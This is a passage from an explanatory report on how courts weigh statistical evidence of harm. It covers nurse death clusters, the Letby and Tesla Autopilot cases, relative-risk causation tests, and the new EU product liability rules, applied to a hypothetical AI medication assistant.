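Murder by medical staff is also extremely rare. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any one practitioner is a murderer at around one in millions. If those odds are 1 to 5 million, a cluster that is a million times as probable with a murderer as without one raises them only to 1 to 5. Other evidence can change the odds greatly. Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, had falsified their medical records, and someone had altered patients' wills in his favour. Green and colleagues therefore want a cluster to prompt a search for such evidence. If a careful search finds none, that counts in the suspect's favour.

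A cluster of deaths can have explanations other than chance or murder. Staff in a Toronto neonatal ward suspected a nurse of causing a cluster of deaths, and later discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. In an English ward, deaths began to rise on the date that the supplier of milk formula changed. Working patterns can also create a false association between a nurse and deaths. At one hospital, most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so more deaths occurred while the typical full-time nurse was on duty than while she was off. A careful nurse may also look worse than a careless one, because she discovers deaths sooner and the hospital then records them in her shift.

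A small p-value does not rule out any of these explanations. When the American nurse Jane Bolding stood trial in 1988, an epidemiologist testified that the probability of so many cardiac arrests happening by chance was 1 in 100 trillion. Her patients had cardiac arrests 47.5 times as often as other nurses' patients. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her with a criminal act.

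Investigators can introduce bias when they decide which deaths are suspicious, whether the suspect had the opportunity to cause each one, and which periods without her are similar enough to compare. If each decision inflates the apparent ratio of deaths by 17%, all three together inflate it by 60%. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists received the same autopsy findings on a child. They were more likely to call the death a homicide if they read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Researchers dispute whether pathologists may properly consider such facts, but the result shows that a pathologist who knows which nurse is under suspicion might classify deaths differently.

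The report's main remedy is to withhold that information at first. The doctors who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty. The investigators should also get advice on hospital procedures from people outside the hospital, since managers may prefer to blame one employee rather than examine their own staffing decisions. An AI company could audit its assistant in the same way, by giving the pharmacists transcripts from several systems without telling them which system is its own or which patients were later harmed.

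### The dispute over Lucy Letby

The Royal Statistical Society's advice is relevant to the disputed English case of Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that she is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital. At her trial, the prosecution used a chart showing which nurses were on duty for each of 25 deaths and collapses. It also relied on medical experts, blood tests and notes that Letby had written.

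Witness Directory's *Peter Green, a Professor of Statistics Questions Rota Evidence Against Letby* (2024) quotes Green, the lead author of the 2022 report, as objecting that the chart omits events that happened when Letby was not on duty. These included at least six other deaths and numerous collapses. He also objects that the chart does not allow for her working more shifts than other nurses. The magazine Private Eye, which has been critical of the trial, notes that neither side called a statistician.

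If a chart shows one nurse present at every listed event, how much it proves depends on how the events were chosen. The pattern is striking if doctors chose them from all the deaths and collapses on the ward without knowing who was on duty. If her presence influenced their choice, the pattern is at least partly a product of the selection. Jurors can't tell from the chart which of these happened, so they also need the omitted events and an account of how the doctors made their selection.

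The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in July 2024 (obiterj, *Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026). The following February her lawyers applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send a case back to the appeal court. The commission's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) confirms that a review is under way and stresses that the courts decide guilt or innocence. In July 2026 the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, which Hits Radio understands to be an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. In November her lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged disclosure failures (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*,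 2026).

A separate public inquiry examined how the hospital responded to the danger. In September 2026 its chair blamed a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026). The convictions still stood in early December 2026.

### Thirty-two overdoses where 20 were expected

In the medication case, users of the assistant had 32 overdoses in a year. Suppose that an epidemiologist, using records of similar patients who do not use it, would have expected 20. If overdoses are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and

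P(32 or more) = 1 − Σ (e^(−20) × 20^k / k!), summed over k = 0 to 31, ≈ 0.8%

The epidemiologist can tell the jury that if the assistant adds no risk, an excess this large will occur in about one year out of 120. Concluding from this that the assistant is 99.2% likely to be responsible would be the prosecutor's fallacy. A count of exactly 32 has a probability of 7.0% if the true average is 32 and 0.34% if it is 20, so the likelihood ratio is about 21 in favour of the higher average. This comparison favours the claimant as much as possible, because no other average makes a count of 32 more probable.

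Now suppose that nobody suspected this medicine in advance. The claimant's lawyers went through 50 medicines that patients ask the assistant about, each with 20 expected overdoses, and found one with 32. If the assistant adds no risk for any of them, the chance of finding at least one such excess is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)^50 ≈ 33%

If the lawyers also split each medicine's patients into four age groups and look for an equally improbable excess in each, they make 200 searches, and the chance of finding at least one such excess rises to about 80%. An expert who reports only the successful search makes the coincidence look much rarer than it is.

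The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of searches. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 50 medicines, the lawyers would need a count that would occur by chance with a probability of at most 0.1%, which means at least 36 overdoses instead of 32. Bayes' rule also supports caution. If the assistant raises overdoses from 20 to 32 for just one medicine in 50, the prior odds that the lawyers have found that medicine are 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio of 21 raises the probability to only 30%.

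A better check is for the lawyers to name the medicine now and count next year's overdoses. Since they would be testing only one medicine, a second count of 32 would need no correction. Elffers reasoned in a similar way when he left the p-values for de Berk's other two wards unadjusted. But new data helps only if the people collecting it do not know what the lawyers hope to find, and the investigators in de Berk's case knew whom they suspected.

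The 0.8% also depends on a steady rate of overdoses. If the rate varies with shortages, new packaging and the weather, with a standard deviation of 20% from one year to the next, the probability of 32 or more is 3.8%, nearly five times as high (assuming the variation follows a gamma distribution, the usual choice). The epidemiologist can estimate this variation from several years of records from before the assistant's release. One year would not be enough, as the renamed ward in de Berk's case shows.

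An error in the baseline of 20 overdoses can matter more than any of this. People who consult an assistant about doses may take more medicines than other patients, or be more confused about them. If the right baseline for them is 28, the probability of 32 or more overdoses is 25%, so the excess is unremarkable.

### When one side's incidents are easier to find

Selective reporting can create an apparent excess of incidents even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose there are 40 overdoses among users of the assistant and 40 in an equally large group of similar patients. After news reports about the assistant, doctors ask about it and record what they learn, so 80% of the users' overdoses reach the database, compared with 50% of the other group's. The database contains 32 overdoses among users and 20 among the others.

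The company can produce the opposite error. If its staff review the 32 overdoses and remove 12 that they attribute to "user error", the count falls to 20, the same as the comparison group's, and the excess disappears. Some of those patients may have misread a label, but patients in the comparison group misread labels too, and nobody has removed their overdoses. Reviewers must apply the same written rule to both groups, and they should do so without knowing which patients used the assistant.

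A lawyer who receives a table of incidents can ask for the relevant records missing from it. In de Berk's case, these were records of incidents during other nurses' shifts. The missing records about the assistant would cover overdoses among similar patients who didn't use it, and dangerous answers that led to no injury. Public lists of AI incidents rarely include either kind of record, because people report an incident when they notice both a harm and an AI system. Such a list can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, or whether it happens more often than it would without the system.

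### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida had to decide what a jury could hear about other accidents. The case concerned Autopilot, a set of features that can steer a Tesla and control its speed while the driver supervises. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts.

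On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, on a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

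McGee admitted that he had been looking down and that it was his job to drive safely. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking, and the parties disputed which features were still working. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, did too little to keep their attention on the road, and operated on roads it was not designed for. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it. Claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial.

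The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore conceded that people used phones while driving before Autopilot existed, and that other drivers run the stop sign at the same junction without it. His concessions raise the question of a baseline, because a crash on Autopilot is evidence against the system only to the extent that such crashes would have been rarer without it.

### Three earlier crashes in, 229 out

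The plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury about other crashes on Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom ruled on 13 July 2025, the day before the trial was due to begin. Under the rule she applied, which the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) takes from earlier appeal decisions, evidence of previous accidents is admissible only if

- they are substantially similar to the accident in the case
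- they did not happen too long before it
- the evidence is useful enough to outweigh any unfair prejudice or confusion

The party offering the evidence must prove all three. The rule does not require identical circumstances, and how similar they must be depends on what the party wants to prove.

Bloom admitted evidence of three other crashes, all within three years of the Key Largo crash. In the 2016 Brown crash, the driver of a 2015 Model S had relied too heavily on Autopilot. In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X was following a slower vehicle that moved aside to avoid an obstruction. The Tesla then sped up and, according to the plaintiffs, failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians ahead. The driver in the Banner crash had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 went under a lorry's trailer at 68 miles per hour.

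Tesla pointed out several differences. None of the three drivers was pressing the accelerator, had briefly looked away to pick something up, or had his hands on the wheel, and none of the cars hit a vehicle parked sideways at the edge of a road. Bloom held that the jury could still hear about the crashes and that such differences affected only how much weight it should give them. One driver had been watching a film, another was asleep and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. The cause of their distraction mattered little for showing that Tesla knew its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive.

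She was more careful about the accelerator. The parties disagreed about whether pressing it had completely disabled the speed control, and only the jury could settle that. The plaintiffs also alleged other defects, including missing warnings and poor monitoring of drivers. So even if the speed control had been completely disabled, the difference might limit what the plaintiffs could use the crashes to prove, but it would not make the crashes irrelevant.

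Bloom excluded another 229 crashes because the plaintiffs had given too little detail about them. A report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covered 211 in which a car on Autopilot had struck something in its path. Tesla had discussed the other 18 in its answers to the plaintiffs. Bloom had asked the plaintiffs for details of every crash, such as the model, the date, the type of collision and how the car's version of Autopilot differed from McGee's. She could not tell which of the 229 had happened before the Key Largo crash or what the cars had hit. The plaintiffs argued that in all 229 Autopilot was on and the driver was not paying enough attention, but without the details Bloom could not decide whether any differences were important.

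She was right to be wary of the larger number. Even with full details of all 229 crashes, no one could have calculated a crash rate without knowing how far Teslas had travelled on Autopilot. The set of 211 included only frontal crashes on Autopilot, so it could not show how often similar crashes happen without it. The three admitted crashes do not give a rate either, but they could show that certain failures had happened before. Incident reports can help to prove what an AI company knew in the same way.

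Bloom also restricted which material from the National Transportation Safety Board the plaintiffs could use. The board investigates serious transport accidents, and federal law bars its conclusions from civil trials. The plaintiffs could therefore use its investigators' factual reports but not its findings on probable cause.

A claimant in the medication case who wants to introduce earlier overdoses should likewise expect the court to ask for the date of each one, the version of the assistant, the medicine, what the patient asked and what the assistant answered. If the claimant alleges that the assistant ignores drug interactions, an overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point may not be similar enough, even though both involved a wrong dose. A change of model between the two overdoses would not necessarily matter if the new version kept the same fault. Most of these details are in the company's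 logs, so the claimant has to request them early.

### Crash rates on different roads

Tesla publishes a safety report that compares the distance its cars travel between crashes on Autopilot with a national average for all cars. Mendel Singer, a statistician, criticised the report at the trial. Such comparisons can be badly misleading even when every number is accurate, because people use driver assistance mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

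Suppose that a driver-assistance system makes no difference to safety. With or without it, cars crash once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads. People drive 90% of their assisted miles on highways, but only 30% of their ordinary miles. Over 100 million miles of each:

| | Assisted driving | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
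| Highway crashes | 45 | 15 |
| Miles on other roads | 10 million | 70 million |
| Crashes on other roads | 20 | 140 |
| All crashes | 65 | 155 |
| Miles per crash | 1.5 million | 645,000 |

Assisted driving appears to be 2.4 times as safe, entirely because of where people use it.

Suppose now that the manufacturer counts only crashes that set off an airbag, while the figure for ordinary driving includes every crash that the police record. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, the manufacturer counts only 13 of the 65 crashes. The system then appears to average 7.7 million miles per crash and to be 12 times as safe as ordinary driving, although it still makes no difference to safety. Differences in the age of the cars, the experience of the drivers and the weather can distort the comparison further.

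To compare two groups fairly, an analyst applies one definition of a crash to both and compares them separately on highways and on other roads. The analyst can then combine the results using the same mix of roads for each group. A system that looks better in the crude comparison may still look better after these adjustments, so showing that the crude comparison was unfair does not show that the system is dangerous.

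The right baseline for the Key Largo crash was ordinary driving on similar rural roads, not an average over all roads, however fairly calculated. Tesla wrote in its manual that the automatic steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers turn the system on elsewhere, including on the road McGee was driving. A rate drawn mostly from highway miles is weak evidence about how the system performs on a two-lane road with a stop sign.

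In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Its share of the compensation, together with punitive damages, came to about $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not show how the jurors weighed Singer's testimony or the three earlier crashes. The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Autopilot contributed to the crash.

### Comparing the assistant with a pharmacist

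The company in the medication case may want to compare its assistant with human advice. Suppose a telephone line staffed by pharmacists gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 10,000 calls. The assistant's audited rate is 3 in 10,000, so the company's lawyer tells the jury that the assistant is nearly seven times as safe as a pharmacist.

But patients may take different questions to the assistant and the telephone line. If all the assistant's dangerous answers again go to the 1% of patients with an unusual combination of drugs, its failure rate for them is 3%. These patients often prefer to speak to a human because their prescriptions are complicated, so they make 20% of the calls to the telephone line. If the pharmacists also make all their mistakes on those calls, their failure rate for these patients is 1%. The assistant is then three times as likely to fail these patients, even though its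 overall failure rate is lower.

If the claimant is one of those patients, the fair comparison is between 3% and 1%. The company can measure both rates by giving the assistant and pharmacists the same questions, then having other pharmacists grade the answers without knowing their source. If the claimant would not have called a pharmacist, they might have relied on a leaflet, a search engine or a guess, and the company would need the failure rate for that alternative instead.

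## From a general failure rate to one person's injury

A fair baseline can show that users of the medication assistant have 32 overdoses in a year, compared with 20 among similar patients. But a court has to decide the claim of one of those 32 people, and the baseline cannot show whether that person would have been unharmed without the assistant. Courts first struggled with this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, because a tumour or a birth defect usually looks the same whatever caused it.

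### Relative risk and the doubling test

The relative risk, or RR, is the risk of harm among people exposed to something divided by the risk among comparable people who were not exposed. Suppose a disease affects 10 in 10,000 unexposed workers and 30 in 10,000 exposed workers, so the RR is 3. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 10 of the 30 exposed workers who fell ill would have done so anyway, and the exposure accounts for the other 20.

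For any background risk b, the exposed risk is RR × b, and the share of exposed cases attributable to the exposure is

(RR × b − b) / (RR × b) = (RR − 1) / RR

The background risk cancels out, so the share depends only on the RR:

| RR | Share of exposed cases due to the exposure |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 99.95% |

If the relative risk is above 2, the exposure accounts for most of the cases among exposed people. A court that knows nothing else about a claimant can then say that the exposure more likely than not caused the claimant's illness.

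In 1984, in litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, the American judge Jack Weinstein explained why courts need such a threshold. He wrote that regulators may ban a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, but a tort claimant must establish a probability above 50%. The law blog Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes the passage. Some later courts applied the threshold to the RR itself. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a New York federal court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires an RR above 2.

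The Supreme Court of Texas had been more flexible in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. The court thought that requiring more than a doubling of the risk balanced the needs of the law against the limits of science. But it refused to make 2.0 a "litmus test", since studies show only an association and courts must consider other factors.

English courts call this the "doubles the risk" test. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy describe *Novartis Grimsby v Cookson*, in which a former smoker with bladder cancer persuaded the court that chemicals at work had caused it. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), Lord Dyson described the test as a way to decide causation when medical science cannot determine for certain how an injury arose. The UK Supreme Court had discussed the test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011),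 but only in passing. The judges disagreed about it, but Laleng and Feeny conclude in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021) that the judges did not reject it as a matter of law.

### Objections to the test

The formula assumes that the study measured a causal effect. If the exposed workers also smoked more, tobacco may have caused the excess. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy therefore call the threshold a convenient shorthand and warn that epidemiologists do not treat an RR above 2 as proof of causation. An earlier edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* says that epidemiology focuses on general causation, not on what made a particular person ill.

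An RR is also an average. Suppose a chemical multiplies the risk by six for the tenth of people who have a certain gene and has no effect on anyone else. If the background risk is the same for everyone, the overall RR is 1.5. The probability that the chemical caused a claimant's illness is 83% if the claimant has the gene and zero otherwise. In *Gregg v Scott*, Lord Nicholls likewise objected that statistics about other patients do not show whether the claimant would have followed the trend or been an exception.

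The formula also counts only extra cases, so it misses people who would have fallen ill anyway, but later. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) reports that the Reference Manual's epidemiology chapter and the drafters of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, raise this problem. The post argues in response that epidemiologists can calculate the RR separately for different periods after the first exposure.

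That reply only partly succeeds. Suppose that in an unexposed group, 10 people fall ill each year from age 40 to 59. In an identical group exposed at age 30, every illness comes five years early, so 10 people fall ill each year from 35 to 54. Between 35 and 39, only exposed people fall ill, and the formula correctly attributes their illnesses to the exposure. From 40 to 54, both groups have 10 new cases a year. The RR is about 1, so the formula attributes none of the exposed group's cases to the exposure, although it harmed every one of those people. A low RR therefore doesn't prove that an exposure left the claimant unharmed.

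### When the transcript survives

In the medication case, suppose the company still has the claimant's transcript, and it shows the assistant recommending a dangerous dose. With the overdose rates assumed earlier for dangerous answers and for other conversations,

RR = (1/50) ÷ (1/100,000) = 2,000

and the share is 1,999/2,000, or 99.95%. The 600 dangerous answers in a year lead to 12 overdoses, while 600 ordinary conversations would lead to 0.006.

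Without the transcript, the claimant can prove only that they used the assistant. The RR for using it is 32/20, or 1.6, which gives the 37.5% calculated earlier. The transcript makes such a difference because it changes the exposure from "used the assistant" to "received a dangerous answer".

The 99.95% figure holds only if users who received dangerous answers were otherwise comparable to those who did not. Patients with unusual drug combinations may not be comparable, but even if their background risk is ten times the ordinary one, the RR is still 200 and the share is 99.5%. If it is a hundred times the ordinary one, the share is 95%. The share falls to 50% only if the background risk reaches 1 in 100 conversations, a thousand times the ordinary level.

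Facts about the claimant could matter much more. If the user had already swallowed the tablets before asking the question, the answer did not cause the overdose. If the assistant recommended four tablets and a blood test suggests that the user took twelve, the answer may not have caused it either. The company's lawyer should check the timestamps and the toxicology report before hiring an epidemiologist to argue about the RR. The claimant must also prove that the company's conduct caused the dangerous answer.

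### A small increase in a common harm

Claims of psychological harm can be much harder to prove. If 300 of a companion chatbot's 10,000 heavy users become depressed in a year, compared with 200 of 10,000 similar non-users, the RR is 1.5. The chatbot caused about 100 of the 300 cases, or one third, but nobody can tell which ones. If each depressed user sues with only this evidence, all 300 lose. If the RR were 2.1, every depressed user could win full damages, although 48% of them would have become depressed anyway.

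Sampling error makes little difference here. The 95% interval for the RR is about 1.26 to 1.79, so the share is between 20% and 44%. A bigger worry is that users and non-users may not be comparable, because lonely people may be more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to become depressed. If loneliness raises the users' background risk by half, it explains the whole excess. The overdose claim could still hold with an error hundreds of times as large.

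A claimant can raise the probability above the average by showing that other causes are unlikely. Suppose that 140 of the 200 expected cases, but only 30 of the extra 100, are in people who have been depressed before. That leaves 130 depressed users with no such history, and the chatbot accounts for 70 of them, or 54%. Messages in which the chatbot urged the claimant to stop seeing friends could raise the probability further.

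A court could also award every claimant a third of their losses. English courts have done something similar in asbestos cases, though such awards are exceptional. In *Heneghan*, no single defendant had doubled the man's risk of lung cancer, so each paid in proportion to the asbestos exposure it was responsible for.

### Buses, gatecrashers and statistical proof

In *Cookson*, other evidence had established that the claimant worked with the chemicals, and statistics helped the court decide what the chemicals had done. Courts are warier when statistics are the only evidence of who harmed the claimant. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), Betty Smith was driving at night in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could not identify the bus. Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a route on that street, but other buses could also use it. The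 state's highest court held that this was not enough evidence for a jury to find the company liable, even if the mathematical chances somewhat favoured Smith.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a purer example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid, and there are no tickets or witnesses to show who did. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that is enough for liability, the organiser can sue all 1,000, win every case and collect again from the 499 who paid.

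In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people resist such evidence because they underestimate the probability. He told participants about a lawsuit brought after a bus ran over a dog. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on the road. Others learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus, and that his records were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but those who had heard about the attendant were far more willing to hold the company liable. Experienced judges were as reluctant as students to rely on the traffic figures. Wells concluded that people want evidence they would have to doubt if the defendant turned out not to be responsible. If the bus turned out to be grey, the attendant's record would be wrong, but the company would still run 80% of the buses.

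Philosophers have tried to justify this preference. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a verdict needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the disputed fact. A blue bus going past can cause an attendant to write "blue", but the accident had no causal connection with the company's share of the traffic. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) instead ask whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the fact had been different. They connect sensitivity with incentives. If courts held spectators liable because 50.1% had gatecrashed, a spectator would gain nothing by paying, since one ticket hardly changes the percentage.

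The medication case shows how these theories differ from a simple probability threshold. Suppose there is no transcript. Under the earlier assumptions, a claimant with an unusual drug combination had a 98% chance of having received a dangerous answer. A claimant with no known special risk but a monitoring flag on the conversation had an 83% chance. The claimant with the flag has the better kind of evidence by Thomson's and Enoch's tests, because the monitor reacted to that conversation, whereas the 98% would be the same whatever the assistant had answered.

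Those who accept statistical proof, such as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, reply that all evidence is probabilistic. The value of an eyewitness, too, depends on how often such witnesses are right. Suppose 1,000 people with the 98% claim sue. A court that rejects them all wrongly turns away about 980 people, whereas if it accepts them all, the company pays about 20 claims it does not owe. The incentive argument is also weaker here than for the gatecrashers, because the company can change how often its assistant endangers these patients, while a spectator cannot change the proportion who paid.

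The strongest practical reason to hesitate is that better evidence might exist. David Kaye, who later co-wrote the Reference Manual's statistics guide, suggested in 1979 that a claimant's failure to produce such evidence can lower the probability below the bare statistic. In the medication case, however, the company controls the records, so a court should hold a missing transcript against the claimant only if the claimant could have kept it.

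### Logs and replays

A log is case-specific evidence in both Thomson's and Enoch's senses, because it would be different if the assistant had given a different answer. A useful log contains the messages, the times, the exact model version, the settings, the company's standing instructions, and any memories or documents that the system added to the prompt. If the claimant has only a screenshot, the log can help show whether the screenshot is genuine.

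If there is no log but the claimant remembers the question, an expert can send it to the same model version again. One attempt proves little, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and their answers can vary even with that randomness turned off. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Small rounding differences, which depended on how many requests the server processed together, changed the text.

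Suppose the expert replays the claimant's question 100 times and gets 30 dangerous answers. The starting probability that the claimant received one is then about 30% instead of 3 in 10,000. The overdose, with its ratio of 2,000, raises that probability to 99.9%.

Even if all 100 replays are safe, the company can't conclude that the claimant invented the dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the assistant could still answer this question dangerously up to about 3% of the time. At that rate, given the overdose, the probability that the claimant received a dangerous answer would be 98%. It falls below 50% only if the rate for this question is under about 1 in 2,000, and the company would need about 6,000 safe replays to lower the upper bound that far. These calculations assume that the claimant remembers the question accurately and that the ratio of 2,000 applies to it. If the transcript survives,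 a replay that doesn't reproduce the dangerous answer is not by itself a reason to doubt the transcript, because the assistant may give that answer only rarely.

Replays show how often the model gives a dangerous answer to the claimant's question, but they can't show which answer the claimant received. Even if the assistant gave this claimant a safe answer, the replays would produce 30 dangerous ones. So replays are also statistical evidence, though about a single question rather than 2 million conversations. Their best use may be to support testimony. A claimant who remembers the assistant recommending eight tablets is more credible if it often recommends eight in the replays.

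The version matters for the other causal link too. Suppose the old version gives 60 dangerous answers in 200 replays and a corrected version gives none. This is good evidence that the correction would have prevented the overdose, provided the company could have made it in time. If the company has deleted the old version, an expert can replay the question only on a different system. The claimant's lawyer should ask the company at the start to preserve the model, its instructions and its settings, as well as the logs.

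### Malfunctions as evidence

A claimant with a complete log may still be unable to explain why the assistant failed. American product law partly addresses this problem through the malfunction doctrine. In many states, a clear malfunction is circumstantial evidence of a defect and is enough to get the case to a jury. The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") in negligence law, which allows a jury to infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes.

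Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extending the malfunction doctrine to negligence claims against AI developers. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could then have a jury decide whether the developer was careless, without calling an expert. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions, and a medication assistant that recommends ten times the safe dose would meet at least the second.

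The proposal is partly a response to the shortage of independent experts. Many people who understand the leading models have worked for the companies that build them, still own shares in those companies or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan expects that some injured people with good claims would otherwise struggle to find an expert witness.

However, a single bad answer can be weak evidence of carelessness. If a carefully built assistant gives dangerous answers 3 times in 10,000 and a carelessly built one 6 times, a dangerous answer only doubles the odds that the company was careless. The doctrine is easier to defend as a rule about who should have to produce evidence, since the company can explain what precautions it took. The jury could still find for the company. The doctrine would not help prove causation, so the claimant would have to prove separately that the answer led to the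 overdose.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law already allows some claimants to rely on the failure rate of a group of products. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a type of pacemaker that was 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal, according to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*. The court concluded that national courts could classify every device in such a group as defective without proof that the patient's own device was, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. The dispute concerned the cost of replacing the pacemakers, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* explains, so nobody had to prove that a faulty device had injured a patient. An overdose claimant, by contrast, would have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

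Two years later, in *Sanofi Pasteur*, the same court allowed national judges to infer both defect and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes that ruling as a precursor to the presumptions in the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), which applies from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

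The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court may also require the company to compile documents that don't yet exist and to present complicated digital evidence in an understandable form.

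The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

In its explanatory notes, the European Union counts a product without legally required logging as breaking a safety rule. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. In an AI case, the claimant does not have to explain the system's inner workings to qualify for this lower standard. The company can rebut every presumption.

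These rules could change the result for the claimant whose probability of causation is 37.5%. If the company has the transcript and refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the assistant is defective. An overdose is typical of a defect that produces dangerous doses, so the court might then presume causation as well. The company could reply that 20 of the 32 overdoses had nothing to do with dangerous answers. The directive does not specify whether that would rebut the presumption, or whether a presumed defect counts as an established one when the court decides whether to presume causation. If the company no longer has the transcript, the parties could argue about whether it was "at the defendant's disposal".

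The directive does not give a percentage for "likely". The word should help most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It would be hard to apply to the depressed chatbot user whose only evidence is a one-third chance.

The old directive still covers products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. But an update, or an AI system's continued learning, can modify a product so substantially that the law treats it as newly released. A claimant injured in 2027 by an assistant launched in 2025 may therefore need its version history to find out which rules apply.

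### National implementation

The 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

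In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October on modernising product liability law, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that parliament passed the law that week. It covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

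A claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that clearly conflicts with it. The new national laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty, and Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

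The directive also leaves national negligence law in place. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules.

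## What test results say about the company's fault

A claimant who proves that the medication assistant caused an overdose must still prove negligence, which also depends on what the company knew and what it did about it. The company's own test results are often the best evidence of both.

### Knowledge of the danger

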